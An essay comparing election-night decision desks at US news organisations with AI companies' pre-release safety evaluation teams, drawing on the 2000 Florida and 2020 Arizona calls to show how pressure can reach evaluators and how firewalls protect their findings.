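# Shielding AI safety evaluators from pressure over model releases: what election decision desks show

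## The two decisions and the ways pressure reaches them

A decision desk is the unit at a news outlet that decides when the organisation can declare a winner in an election race. In the United States, these desks are mostly small teams of journalists, statisticians and political scientists, and voters take their announcements as the result on election night. Evaluation teams at companies that build advanced AI models do a comparable job. They test a new model before release and judge whether it is dangerous. Both groups answer a factual question for an employer with a large stake in the answer.

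### Why the press announces the winner

American news organisations began calling elections because no public body does it. A presidential election consists of fifty-one elections, one in each state and one in Washington, D.C., all under different rules, and no national commission declares the winner, as Olson and Koenig explain in *Why do the news media call races in U.S. elections?* (2020). The states count the votes and keep the official record, but certification takes them from several days to more than a month, according to WHYY's *News media don't run elections. Why do they call the winners?*, and nobody in the federal government keeps the public informed in the meantime. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that began as a newspaper cooperative, first did so in 1848, when it spent 72 hours and $1,000, then an exorbitant sum, gathering returns by telegraph to report that Zachary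 Taylor had won. The television networks began doing their own analyses in 1960.

A race call, which the networks prefer to call a "projection," is a public statement that a candidate has won or will win. It has no legal force, as Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani correctly pointed out when the AP and the networks called the 2020 election for Joe Biden.

A decision desk is, as ABC News told Congress, "a separate unit of professionals charged with deciding whether and when to make projections" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Election Night Coverage by the Networks*, 2001, the record of a hearing on the networks' mistakes in the 2000 election). The desk follows the incoming vote count, statistical models and, at most networks, exit polls, which are interviews with people leaving the polling place. Meir's *How does AP call races?* explains that the AP bases its decision on whether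 anyone who is behind can still catch up. Not every outlet keeps a desk. Singh's *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (2026) reports that for the 2026 midterms the Wall Street Journal relied solely on the AP's calls, while Fox News and CBS News planned to make their own projections from the AP's count and their own modelling.

### What evaluators do before a release

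An AI company's evaluation team takes a finished or nearly finished model and runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could carry out, or seriously help with, things such as cyberattacks or weapons development. To test for hacking, the team might put the model in a mock-up of a company's computer network and see how far it can break in. To test for help with biological weapons, they might give it laboratory problems that usually defeat novices and ask specialists to grade the answers. Much of the work is getting the model to perform as well as it can, with suitable tools and without its usual refusals, because a model that fails a badly designed test may still have the dangerous capability.

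The team then compares the results with a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the company has said it will apply particular safeguards or stop. Companies publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. A decision desk also has a threshold, though a simpler one. The AP must be "100% certain" that the trailing candidate has no path to victory.

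### The finding and the decision

Each of these jobs involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is the finding, a judgement of fact made by the people whose job is to assess the evidence, such as that a candidate has won Ohio or that a model can break into a well-defended network. The second is what the organisation will do. A news network decides whether and when to put the call on air. An AI company makes a release decision, choosing whether to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model based on the finding and other considerations.

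A finding need not be a yes or a no. WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years* describes two other findings the AP can report. A race is "too early to call" when officials are still counting a large share of the ballots, and "too close to call" when nearly everything has been counted and no clear winner has emerged. Evaluators need to be able to make the same distinction. One team may run out of time before it can tell whether a model crosses a threshold, while another may test thoroughly and find the model right at the threshold. If both report "no clear result", the company will not know whether more testing would help.

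The finding and the decision should be kept apart because different considerations properly bear on each. Ratings and a campaign's anger are irrelevant to how Arizona voted, just as a launch date is irrelevant to whether a model can break into a computer network. Some commercial and public considerations may well be relevant to the release, however. A company can reasonably ask who would benefit from the model, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether people can already get something just as capable elsewhere. A television network has much less left to weigh once its desk has reached a finding, although it still chooses when and how to announce it.

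News organisations protect the finding with a firewall, a rule or arrangement that keeps people with a stake in the answer from influencing those who produce it. NewscastStudio's *NBC News creates first permanent decision desk* (2015) noted that the team in NBC's new permanent room works on election night with no access to other news coverage. Arnon Mishkin, who runs the desk at Fox News, said in 2024 that his team would likewise have a room to itself and that he had no worries about interference. Media Matters, an advocacy group critical of Fox, replied that executives can still step in between the desk's report and the audience. The two statements are compatible, because a firewall can protect the finding while management still decides whether to broadcast it.

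### Five routes

Pressure can reach the finding, or the use that people make of it, by at least five routes.

Someone can move the threshold. On the morning after the 2020 election, with Trump's camp furious that Fox had called Arizona for Biden, the network's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, suggested calling no more states until officials had certified the results. Mediaite's *Fox News Execs Were 'Freaking Out' After Biden Arizona Call* reports this, drawing on *The Divider*, a book by the journalists Peter Baker and Susan Glasser. An AI company would do the same if it raised the level of hacking skill it counts as dangerous just after a new model had reached the old level. Thresholds do sometimes need revision, so a change alone is weak evidence of pressure, but it should arouse suspicion when the people making it already know the result and dislike it.

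Cutting the time or data available for a test weakens it even if the threshold stays the same. Early on 8 November 2000, newspaper editors who were past their deadlines called the AP and demanded to know why it had not yet declared a president, while votes were still coming in. A company could give its evaluators three days with a model instead of the planned three weeks, or an early version instead of the one it intends to sell. Outside testers are vulnerable to this too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that uses non-public information.

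Someone senior can also override the result by setting it aside or holding it back. According to *The Divider*, three days after the 2020 vote, Fox News president Jay Wallace refused to let the desk call Nevada for Biden even after other networks had. The equivalent in an AI company would be a chief executive who declared a model below a threshold when the evaluators had found it above. A chief executive who accepted the finding and released the model anyway, for stated reasons, might be making a bad release decision, but would leave the finding intact for others to see.

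Pressure can also act less visibly, by changing how a finding is presented rather than the finding itself. ABC News admitted after the 2000 election that its journalists had sometimes said on air that a candidate had "won" a state when the desk had only projected a win, which left out the margin of error. ABC did not blame pressure for this, but the example shows how much the public account can change even when no one alters the finding. A company's public report could similarly turn "we could not rule out serious help with a weapon" into "we saw no evidence of serious help with a weapon". Outsiders would have trouble noticing because, according to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely contains enough detail to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

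Finally, an organisation can punish the people who gave the answer or deny them resources. *The Divider* reports that Fox dismissed Bill Sammon and Chris Stirewalt, two of the editors behind the Arizona call, and presented the departures as a retirement and a restructuring. Fox replied that it had stood by the Arizona call and that the call had proved correct. This is true, but it doesn't address the book's claims about Nevada or the two editors. An AI company could pass over an evaluator for promotion, or leave the team short of the computing power it needs for its next round of tests.

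The routes differ in how easy they are to detect afterwards. Overriding the evaluators leaves a disagreement that some people will usually remember. A short test or a convenient threshold is harder to detect, because the evaluators sign the resulting finding themselves and nobody needs to contradict them. Punishing an evaluator affects the next finding, because the colleagues who remain have seen what happened.

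### Who presses

A news organisation's owners and executives see the audience figures. After the Arizona call, Fox's viewers began turning to Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel, and the network's ratings specialist warned a meeting that Fox might fall to second or third place in some hours, "maybe permanently". Presenters face the audience directly. Media Matters, citing a recording that the New York Times reviewed, reported that the Fox anchors Bret Baier and Martha MacCallum wanted the network to consider how viewers would react, as a "layer" beyond statistics, when it projected results. (Baier has said, about an email from the same weeks, that he fully supported the desk's call.) Campaigns attack the people on the desk. Two days after the vote, the Trump campaign issued a press release attacking Mishkin, headlined *A Clinton-Voting, Biden-Donating Democrat Runs the Fox News Decision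 Desk* (2020).

Rivals can exert pressure without saying anything to anyone. David Westin, then president of ABC News, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that when four competitors have named the next president and you have not, "there is a lot of competitive pressure, no matter what anybody tells you." In PEN America's *Behind the Decision Desk* (2020), a panel discussion, Sam Feist of CNN insisted that much had changed since 2000 and that the networks no longer race one another. Mishkin agreed that nobody was competing to be first, but added that "we're all competitive animals". Westin's account seems more persuasive, because he was explaining a failure of his own organisation, whereas Feist was reassuring the public less than three weeks before an election.

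Several groups also have a stake in an AI company's release decisions. Product teams have a launch date to meet, executives have made promises to investors, and customers are waiting for the upgrade. A government may want the model for its own purposes, or may want it kept from others. A rival that releases first puts every other company in roughly the position that Westin described.

### Too early and too late

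An organisation can decide too early, as the networks did when they called Florida for Al Gore and later for George W. Bush on the same night in 2000. It can also keep waiting after the evidence is good enough. Waiting too long attracts less ridicule, but it is still an error and it harms people. Rumours can spread while a race stays uncalled, and CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) warned that some candidates might treat an ordinary delay as a sign of fraud.

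At the 2001 hearing, Congressman Steve Buyer accused the networks of calling one state too early and another too late on the same night. He said they had called Michigan for Gore 83 minutes before their shared polling service did, then took almost two hours after the polls closed to call Ohio for Bush. The committee's investigators found no intentional bias. ABC responded to the complaint about slow calls by arguing that a candidate's final margin is weak evidence of how soon the data could have justified a call. That is a fair point, and it also makes undue delay very hard for outsiders to prove.

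If an AI company releases a model too early, people who want help with an attack may get it before adequate safeguards exist. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot take them back. If it releases the model too late, people go without a useful tool in the meantime, including those who would have used it to defend computer networks. A false alarm also makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

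A stricter standard of proof reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The AP demands certainty, so it retracts few calls but is sometimes slow. CBS concluded after 2000 that it had to be ready "to be second or even last". More time and better data can reduce both kinds of error, which is one reason cutting time or data does so much damage.

Pressure can push towards either error. In 2000, rivals' announcements pushed desks to call a race too soon, and in 2020 a campaign, an audience and several executives pushed one desk to stop calling races at all. Waiting when in doubt is therefore a weak defence. Scott's proposal to wait for certification would have sounded cautious to anyone who did not know where it came from. In an AI company, the launch date will usually push evaluators towards finding a model safe. But lawyers who fear a scandal, or executives who want to keep a powerful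 model for the company's own use, have reason to prefer the opposite finding, so a firewall has to keep them out as well.

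## How a decision desk makes a call and keeps others out of it

A statistical model uses vote totals to estimate the final result of a race. Analysts then judge whether the estimate is safe, and a set number of them have to agree. Someone senior usually signs off before a producer passes the call to the studio, where a presenter reads it on air. Most firewalls at American news organisations govern the later stages, where people use their judgement. The earlier stages matter too, because analysts under no pressure will still get a race wrong if their data are bad.

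### The count

For the November 2026 midterms, the AP said it would send more than 4,000 reporters to county election offices and polling places and supply the totals to the desks at ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC, according to Singh. All of those networks except Fox also use SSRS, a research firm that bought the exit-polling company Edison Research in 2025. The main rival count comes from Decision Desk HQ, a private election-data firm whose clients include NewsNation, Newsmax and the social network X. Decision Desk HQ gets about 80% of its votes from official election websites, partly with software that checks them repeatedly, and the rest from reporters.

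Many outlets that announce winners make no calls of their own. *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election* (Pratz, 2026) explains that NPR works with the AP on its race calls. The cable channel MS NOW relies on the AP entirely, and Bloomberg and Reuters only report other organizations' calls. The New York Times accepts the AP's call in most contests but reviews the competitive ones itself, using precinct data and its own forecasting model, and may call them before or after the AP. A viewer who sees a dozen outlets name the same winner may therefore be seeing two or three separate judgements.

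### The arithmetic

To work out whether the trailing candidate can still catch up, take a race with two candidates in which officials have counted a fraction c of the vote and the leader is ahead by L, measured as a share of the counted vote. That lead amounts to Lc of all the votes in the race. To draw level, the trailing candidate must win the remaining votes, a fraction 1 − c, by the same amount. The share of the remaining votes that this requires is

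1/2 + Lc / (2(1 − c)).

The extra 2 is there because a candidate's lead in a two-way vote is twice the distance between their share and 50%. A candidate who takes 60%, for example, wins by 20 points.

Suppose a state will count 1,000,000 votes and has counted 800,000. The leader has 420,000 and the other candidate 380,000, so the lead is 40,000 votes and L is 5%. To tie, the trailing candidate has to win the last 200,000 votes by 40,000, which means getting 120,000 of them, or 60%. The formula gives the same answer: 0.5 + (0.05 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.2) = 0.6.

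Whether the trailing candidate can win 60% of the last 200,000 ballots depends on where they come from. The race is over if they are from counties where that candidate has been getting 45%, but it may not be if they are postal ballots from the candidate's strongest city. In Nieman Reports' *How the AP Calls Elections*, Sally Buzbee, the AP's executive editor until 2021, describes the AP's call in Wisconsin in 2016. At about 1:30 or 2 a.m., a large batch of votes arrived from Milwaukee, which favoured Hillary Clinton. The AP's staff could see that her margin there was too small to overcome Donald Trump's lead in the rest of the state, so they called Wisconsin, and with it the presidency, for Trump.

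Fox's early call of Arizona in 2020 shows how close a trailing candidate can come to the share of the remaining vote they need. Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024) reports that Joe Biden led by 8.5 points with an estimated 73% of the vote counted, and that Trump, who therefore needed about 61% of the rest, got 59%. That was much more than analysts had expected from the pre-election data.

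The least reliable number in the formula is c, because nobody knows how many ballots are left until the count is over. If turnout in the invented race was higher than expected, and 400,000 ballots remain instead of 200,000, the lead is still 40,000 votes but the trailing candidate needs only 55% of the remaining ballots. Desks have estimated the remaining vote differently. In 2000 the networks and the AP all relied on Voter News Service (VNS), a company they owned jointly, for exit polls, vote counts and forecasts. VNS estimated the remaining vote from the proportion of precincts that had reported, assuming that all precincts were the same size. Its director told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that one could call this method crude. In Florida it put the outstanding vote at about half its true size. Decision Desk HQ estimates the total turnout, subtracts the votes already reported,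 and revises the estimate during the night. The AP uses past voting patterns and data on early voting.

### The model and the judgement

A statistical model does the same calculation in more detail, county by county, and attaches a margin of error. It also relies on an assumption about the votes not yet reported. Arnon Mishkin of Fox said on the 2020 PEN America panel that the traditional models all assumed a county's first votes would look much like the rest. That assumption became unsafe when Democrats began voting by post in much larger numbers than Republicans, because the early totals might be nearly all postal votes or nearly all election-day votes. Fox rebuilt its models, which by 2024 accounted for the type of vote in states that publish it, according to Axios' *Inside Fox News' decision desk ahead of Election Day* (2024).

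A desk can call some races with hardly any votes counted. In a state that has favoured one party for decades, it may check that the exit poll or the first few returns look normal and call the race as soon as the polls close. CNN called 26 states this way in 2000, using exit polls, and got all of them right.

Close races take longer and leave more to the analysts' judgment. ABC gave Congress a list of eight things its desk considered when calling a race from real votes, including the size of the lead in each model, the number and location of the precincts that had reported, the likely number of uncounted absentee ballots, how far the exit poll had differed from the count, and the share that the trailing candidate still needed. ABC gave no weights for these items and no formula for combining them. Two competent analysts with the same data could disagree about whether to wait, and an impatient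 executive could push a hesitant analyst into making the call without asking anyone to falsify anything.

### A separate room, pairs of analysts and one producer

In 2000, ABC's desk had four teams of two, made up of people with experience of past elections or training in statistics or political science. Three teams divided the states, and the fourth followed selected House races. Both members of a team had to agree before ABC could project a winner. Two more people watched the overall presidential race and the contest for the Senate, and reported directly to the head of the desk, an experienced election journalist.

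The desk worked in a separate place from the rest of the news operation and communicated with the people running the broadcast through one senior producer in the control room. This limited how many people could ask the analysts why they had not called Ohio yet. It also made pressure easier to trace, since any message from the broadcast side had to pass through a known person. The weakness was that the producer sat among colleagues who had airtime to fill, so the arrangement depended heavily on the producer's character.

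ABC did let its analysts see rival networks' calls. In 2000 the analysts learned little from them, because all the networks were reading the same VNS data, and seeing the calls added to the pressure to follow. ABC had expected the calls to help, since a call by a competent competitor might be a sign that the evidence was good enough. That reasoning would make sense if the competitors had different evidence.

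Two weeks after the election, ABC announced that its analysts would no longer be able to see a television set, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABC News Acts to Avoid Election Gaffes*. Westin, the network's president, wanted projections "uncontaminated by competitive pressures". ABC later gave Congress a vaguer promise to take "all reasonable steps" to insulate the desk from competitors.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether desks have stopped following each other. When the Democrats won the House in 2006, NBC projected the result at 10:57 p.m., ABC followed one minute later, CNN at 11:08, CBS at 11:09 and Fox at 11:18, according to Pew Research Center, which remarked that others often move quickly once one organisation has. On the 2020 panel, Sam Feist of CNN offered another explanation for such clusters, that new numbers reach everyone at about the same time. Both explanations fit the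 2006 times. Arizona in 2020 is better evidence that desks can resist following each other, because Fox called the state on election night and CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC waited until nine days after Election Day.

### Who must agree and who can refuse

Fox required more people to agree on a call than ABC did, and an executive also had to approve it. Roger Ailes, who ran the network, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that all four members of the desk had to support a call before recommending it to John Moody, the vice president for news editorial. Moody could accept the call or question it. If he questioned it, the analysts took him through the numbers until he was satisfied. He also handled retractions.

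As Ailes described the procedure, Moody could hold back a call that the analysts wanted, but he could not start one that they did not want. This protects well against a premature call but not against an executive who keeps refusing because the result is unwelcome, as Fox's president reportedly did over Nevada in 2020. A rule would deal with this if it required the executive to give written reasons, or if it made refusals lapse after an hour unless they rested on a specific doubt about the data. Nothing in Ailes's account suggests that Fox had such a rule.

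The procedure also did not restrict the analysts' own phone calls. John Ellis, the head of the desk, was a first cousin of George W. Bush and spoke to him and his brother Jeb during the night. Ailes replied that Ellis was a good journalist talking to very senior sources, that two of the other analysts were talking to senior Democrats, and that an internal investigation had found no breach of any Fox or VNS rule. That finding reflects badly on the rules, because a firewall that stops producers from talking to analysts should also stop candidates, who are among the people with the most at stake.

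Decision Desk HQ has a similar structure today. The team must agree unanimously on each projection, and Scott Tranter, the firm's head of data science, must approve it. Tranter's job is closer to the analysts' work than Moody's was, so he probably asks better questions, but he is still a senior figure in a business that sells election results. The firm says it puts accuracy ahead of speed, and on the same page it advertises that it beat the AP to 79% of its projections in the 2026 cycle, by a median of 18 minutes. Customers who buy partly because of that record put pressure on the firm even if they never contact it.

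The AP has several levels of approval and uses more of them as a race gets closer. A race caller, usually someone who knows the state's politics, proposes the call. A decision editor then checks the data, which can be quick if the margin is large. In a tight race the editor may tell the caller to wait for, say, another 20% of the vote from a slow-reporting county. Buzbee said that on the tensest and most consequential calls she had to understand the reasoning and sign off herself. The AP's top editor therefore has a veto, much as Moody did. But the AP is a non-profit that supplies outlets of every political leaning, so its editor has less reason than a network executive to fear one party's viewers.

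Requiring more analysts to agree helps less than one might expect, because analysts who look at the same faulty data tend to make the same mistake. If four analysts each had a one in ten chance of approving a bad call, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would approve it once in 10,000 times. But in 2000, ABC's pair and Fox's four both called Florida for Bush from the same VNS figures. Decision Desk HQ, which requires unanimity, withdrew a projection in the Seattle mayor's race in 2025 and another in a New Jersey congressional primary in 2026. The AP has also had to withdraw calls, for instance in a California House race in 2018. Unanimity does reliably allow one doubtful person to stop a call, which is useful when analysts are under pressure to hurry.

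### Rules that leave nothing to argue about

Some firewalls remove the judgement altogether. Tom Johnson, then head of CNN, told Congress that his network would no longer project a winner if the candidates were less than one percentage point apart, even if officials reported that they had counted every ballot. The reason was that the reported count in a very close race may itself be wrong. CNN also decided to call a race from exit polls only when they showed a large lead at poll closing, and otherwise to wait for real votes. It calculated that under the new standards it would have called ten states at least 30 minutes later in 2000, and would never have called Florida.

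Nobody can talk an analyst out of a one-point rule, because the analyst has no discretion over it. Anyone outside the company can also check whether CNN has followed it. But the rule keeps the network from calling some races that are really over, since a lead of half a point is quite safe when only a few hundred ballots remain and the count has been checked. CNN seems to have found the rule too strict. In 2020 it called Arizona for Biden, who won the state by about 0.3 points, so it must have dropped or loosened the rule by then.

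After 2000, every network adopted a similar reform. Since 1985 they had promised not to project a winner in a state until most of its polls had closed, which still let them call Florida for Al Gore while people in its western panhandle, in a later time zone, could vote. ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the AP now promised to wait for the last scheduled closing time in each state, although CBS might describe a state as "leaning" towards a candidate if less than 5% of its voting-age population lived in areas that were still voting. The networks changed the policy even though they did not accept that early calls had kept anyone from voting. The change did them little harm because it bound all of them equally. Waiting is much harder for a company whose rivals can go ahead.

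### A second source

The other main reform was to stop depending on a single supplier of data. ABC's own inquiry found that its desk had wrongly believed on election night that the VNS models included the AP's separate vote count as a check, and ABC promised to make sure that they did in future. CNN said it would pay for its own sample of precincts in the states it expected to be closest. CBS told its analysts to compare VNS figures with the AP's and with state websites, and to find the reason for any difference.

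A second source protects against pressure as well as error. An analyst who wants to wait after four competitors have called a race can defend that decision much more easily with a conflicting count than with an uneasy feeling.

This protection has since become weaker in one respect. VNS later closed, and by 2024 the two big national counts besides Decision Desk HQ's were the AP's and Edison Research's, which supplied ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC. In 2026 those four networks and Fox were all to use the AP's count. Their models and analysts are still separate, but an error in the AP's totals could now reach five desks at once. The desks can still check those totals against official websites and Decision Desk HQ's figures, provided that someone on each desk has that job.

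### In the studio or away from it

NBC and CBS made opposite recommendations about where the decision desk should sit in reports they published in January 2001, according to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*. NBC wanted to isolate the people making the calls so that the pace and competitiveness of the set would not influence them. CBS wanted to move its desk into the election-night studio.

CBS had a good reason, because its desk had spent the night in an office three floors from the studio, working "in a vacuum". The analysts relied on VNS numbers and did not take account of news from Florida that might have made them doubt those numbers. Dan Rather, the anchor, got the desk's calls second-hand through producers and was in no position to question them. The report recommended constant contact between analysts and news gatherers, with a correspondent attached to the desk who could explain to viewers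 why CBS had or had not made a call.

CBS knew that this would expose the analysts to the excitement of the studio, so it decided to put a member of senior management in charge of the desk. This person would need proper training in the data screens and would follow the incoming news, reporting to the president of CBS News on election night. The manager would also have to resist competitive pressure to make a call when other networks had made one but the evidence was not yet good enough.

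CBS was right about its own mistake. The AP, which did not join the late call for Bush, relied partly on reporters and editors in Miami and Washington who knew that many of the uncounted ballots were in Democratic areas. But the remedy relies heavily on one manager, who answers to an executive with a direct interest in not being last. It also exposes analysts to pressure in order to give them information, which is unnecessary. A reporter in Florida can tell an isolated desk that a county's total looks wrong by telephone, or through an editor who sits with the analysts for that purpose. It is much harder to keep analysts in a busy studio from noticing that everyone around them wants a call.

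For those reasons NBC's plan seems the better starting point, as long as somebody is assigned to bring the desk news from outside. NBC kept to the idea in the permanent room it opened in 2015. The CBS objection still matters in an AI company, because evaluators who never speak to the engineers who trained a model may test it badly. They need to know what the engineers know about the model, but not what the sales team has promised.

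### Who may enter, ask and overrule

Jack Welch, the chief executive of NBC's parent company, General Electric, watched NBC's election operation at work on election night in 2000. A rumour followed that he had intervened in the call for Bush, and Congressman Henry Waxman raised it at the hearing. Andrew Lack, the president of NBC News, testified that Welch had been at a network party in the building, had been invited down to observe, and had not interfered. Lack called the story "truly dopey". He may well have been right, but because NBC had let Welch in, it had only Lack's word to offer against the rumour. A rule keeping corporate executives away from the desk on election night protects the network's reputation even when the executive would have behaved perfectly.

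More recent statements about overruling come mostly from interviews. In Politico Magazine's *What Fox News’ Decision Desk Chief Expects for the 2024 Election* (2024), Mishkin said he felt no pressure from Fox's executives to "make our audience happy". His statement is relevant, but it doesn't establish whether the executives can overrule the desk. Gertz had argued a month earlier, in *Fox News does not have an independent decision desk* (2024) for Media Matters, that 2020 showed they could.

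Some people also see Mishkin's contract as a safeguard. He works for Fox as a consultant, not an employee, a detail Adweek repeated from a New York Times profile that presented the desk as one of the few parts of Fox to have stayed independent of Trump. A consultant may have other clients and so less to lose by annoying this one. But a company can drop a consultant by not renewing the contract, which attracts less notice than a dismissal.

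Fox has also changed how it announces the desk's calls. In 2020 the Arizona call appeared on an on-screen map before any anchor was ready to explain it. Mishkin said that the network had since adjusted its communications so that the right anchor would announce each call and explain it. This is a reasonable improvement for viewers, but more people may know about a call before the audience does, and any delay gives them a chance to object. A fixed limit of a few minutes between the desk's decision and the broadcast would keep the benefit and remove most of the risk.

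Some of these protections are written commitments and some are habits. The networks promised in statements to Congress to wait for the last polls to close, and anyone can detect a breach by checking the time of a call. CNN's one-point rule was equally definite while it was in force. ABC's requirement that both analysts agree was also in writing, but outsiders could not tell whether both had really agreed or one had given way. Buzbee described the AP executive editor's practice of stepping in, but no stated margin triggers it. Feist's assurance in 2020 that the networks do not race each other described their attitude. Such customs can last for decades among people who believe in them, but they are weakest when a new executive doesn't know about them or an existing one decides to make an exception.

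Even when a rule is written down, checking whether analysts followed it requires records of what they saw. When ABC investigated its Florida calls, it found that VNS had saved its data screens only twice an hour, at ten and forty minutes past. ABC had called the state for Bush at 2:20 a.m., so the closest record of what its analysts saw was from ten minutes earlier.

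## Where decision desks gave way, and where one held

Most of what outsiders know about pressure on decision desks comes from two elections. In 2000 the networks twice announced a winner in Florida and twice retracted the call, and the pressure on them came mostly from one another. In 2020 a campaign, viewers, two presenters and several executives pressured Fox's decision desk over Arizona and Nevada. Both episodes are well documented because Congress questioned the heads of the news organisations about Florida, and a defamation suit forced Fox to hand over internal messages from the weeks after the 2020 election.

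### Florida goes to Gore

Most of Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time on 7 November 2000, and the rest an hour later. NBC called the state for Al Gore at 7:49, CBS at 7:50, Fox at 7:52, the AP at 7:53 and CNN at 7:55, according to Shepard's *How They Blew It* (2001). ABC's television network followed at 8:02.

The desks relied heavily on a "critical value" from VNS, their shared data supplier, which compared the leader's margin with the margin of error. VNS wanted a value of at least 2.6 before anyone called the state. At 7:50 Gore's was 3.2, and the model estimated his chance of winning at above 99.5%, but these figures were based on few actual votes. Officials had reported 237,115 votes in a state with 8.8 million registered voters, and the desk that CBS shared with CNN had returns from 12 of the 120 sample precincts.

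Three of ABC's analysts thought it was too early. One of them, the political scientist Christopher Achen, had spent four days before the election working out why the VNS models had projected the wrong winner in a 1996 New Hampshire Senate race. He had devised a rule of thumb to keep ABC from repeating the mistake, and he put Gore's chance at more like 85%. Exit polls also missed absentee voters, perhaps 600,000 of them in Florida. When the desk phoned to ask whether it could project Gore the winner, Achen and his colleague Kenneth Goldstein advised against it. By then the other networks were showing Florida for Gore, and Carolyn Smith, who ran ABC's desk, made the call anyway.

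Smith had lectured her staff at a rehearsal that they were not in a race to be first. When Congressman John Dingell later asked why she had overridden the experts, ABC declined to discuss the deliberations and told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the data and the models "fully supported" the call at the time. The models did support it, but ABC had hired Achen to know when the models were untrustworthy, so pointing to their agreement was a poor answer to his doubts. He and Goldstein were also working as liaisons at VNS headquarters, outside the pairs of analysts who had to agree on a call, so they could advise on a call but not vote on it. They also didn't press their doubts very hard. Achen told Shepard that the team, himself included, was wrong.

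Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes of ABC's announcement. A typing error then hid part of the decline, because for half an hour VNS credited him with 43,023 votes in Duval County instead of 4,302. CBS withdrew its call at 9:54, the AP at 9:59, ABC at about 10:00 and NBC at 10:16.

### The sum at two in the morning

By 1 a.m. it was clear that whoever won Florida would be president. At 2:10 VNS showed George W. Bush ahead by 51,433 votes, with an estimated 179,713 still to count. To draw level, Gore needed half of the remaining votes plus half of Bush's lead. As a share of what remained, that came to

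1/2 + 51,433 / (2 × 179,713) = 64.3%.

The VNS screen put it at 63%, probably because minor candidates would take a few of the votes. Fox called Florida and the presidency for Bush at 2:15 or 2:16, depending on the account. NBC and CBS made the same call by 2:18, CNN at 2:18 and ABC at 2:20.

Both numbers in the fraction were wrong. A faulty memory card from one Volusia County precinct, where 219 people had voted, gave Gore a total of about minus 16,000. It also added some votes for Bush, and together these errors inflated his lead by roughly 20,000. About 359,000 ballots were still uncounted, around twice as many as VNS had estimated. The table shows the share Gore needed with each error in place or corrected.

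| Bush's lead | Votes remaining | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51,433 (as shown) | 179,713 (as shown) | 64.3% |
| 31,433 (Volusia corrected) | 179,713 | 58.7% |
| 51,433 | 359,000 (true figure) | 57.2% |
| 31,433 | 359,000 | 54.4% |

The mistaken estimate of the remaining vote did slightly more damage than the memory card. ABC told Congress that neither error alone would have led it to make the call. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the desk for CBS and CNN, thought the call was easy when he made it, but said afterwards that he would never have made it had he known that 360,000 votes were still outstanding. Many of those votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties where Gore could easily win 54%.

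Gore telephoned Bush to concede. CBS put "Bush elected president" on the screen. NBC withdrew its call at 4:00 a.m., and after five weeks of recounts and lawsuits Bush won Florida by 537 votes. An outside review that CNN commissioned concluded that the calls had created a premature impression of a Bush victory and made Gore look like a sore loser during those weeks.

### Whether the networks copied one another

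Most of the networks say they didn't. In 2004 Dan Merkle, who had worked on ABC's desk in 2000, told The American Prospect that the numbers were close to justifying a call anyway: "If FOX hadn't done it somebody else would have, maybe a few minutes later." Linda Mason of CBS, who had chaired her network's inquiry, was more bothered that nobody on its desk had checked the AP's count.

The denials have some merit. Every desk received the same misleading VNS update at 2:10, and competent analysts reading the same bad numbers might well reach the same conclusion within minutes. NBC's denial is the easiest to believe. Sheldon Gawiser, who ran its desk, had been on the phone with Murray Edelman, the editorial director of VNS, pressing him to explain what was preventing a projection. Gawiser told Shepard that he decided to look at the numbers himself because Edelman had no objection to offer.

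That conversation points to a different fault. Gawiser asked for a reason to wait, when the desk needed a sufficient reason to go ahead. An evaluator at an AI company could likewise be asked for a reason to delay a release, and answering "I can't name a specific danger yet" would sound like consent.

ABC's case is harder to defend. Shortly before 2:00, Achen had again advised that it was too soon to call the state. ABC then became the last network to call it, four minutes after the first. Its president, David Westin, admitted to Congress that rivals' calls put pressure on a desk. VNS and the AP saw the same screens and made no call, so the mistake was avoidable even with the data that made it possible.

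In *The Case for Caution*, Konner, a former dean of Columbia University's journalism school, blamed the combination of haste, competition and a single source of data. She had helped write the review for CNN, which described the night as "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy", and she told Dingell that "there is no deadline for getting it right." Her explanation seems right but incomplete. Rivals' calls made waiting harder, though they probably didn't change what analysts believed about Florida, and a desk with no fixed standard of proof could lower its standard a little without noticing. ABC had no such standard; Westin told Congress that his network, unlike VNS, had no minimum critical value.

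### How the AP held out

The AP had called Florida for Gore along with everybody else, and it was under at least as much pressure to call it for Bush. Newspaper editors were demanding a call, and at about 2:30 a.m. the AP's chief executive, Louis Boccardi, phoned the Washington bureau to find out what was going on. Jonathan Wolman, the executive editor, told Shepard that "we felt extremely lonely," and he wondered at the time whether his colleagues were being too cautious because of the earlier mistake.

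The decision was up to Sandy Johnson, the Washington bureau chief. She asked Will Lester, who had helped cover Florida elections for 11 years, whether the AP could call the state. He looked at the figures and answered, "You can't do it." At 2:37 the AP sent an update saying the margin was extremely narrow and officials were still counting. At 3:11, with the lead down to about 6,000, it told editors that the votes still to come from Broward and Palm Beach could change the result. A CBS correspondent read that message on air, to groans from colleagues who had spent much of the past hour discussing why Gore had lost.

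The AP's separate vote count, which people usually credit for this, did help, but the warning was in how Bush's lead shrank over time. The American Prospect reported that network executives later accepted that checking the count would probably have prevented their mistake. At 2:12 it put Bush's lead at 47,854, nearly the same as the VNS figure, so an analyst who glanced at it then would have felt reassured. But the lead in the AP count had been 112,581 at 1:02 and 63,525 at 1:22. It fell to 30,513 at 2:16, just as the networks were making their announcements, and to 15,359 six minutes later. VNS meanwhile showed the lead jumping upwards.

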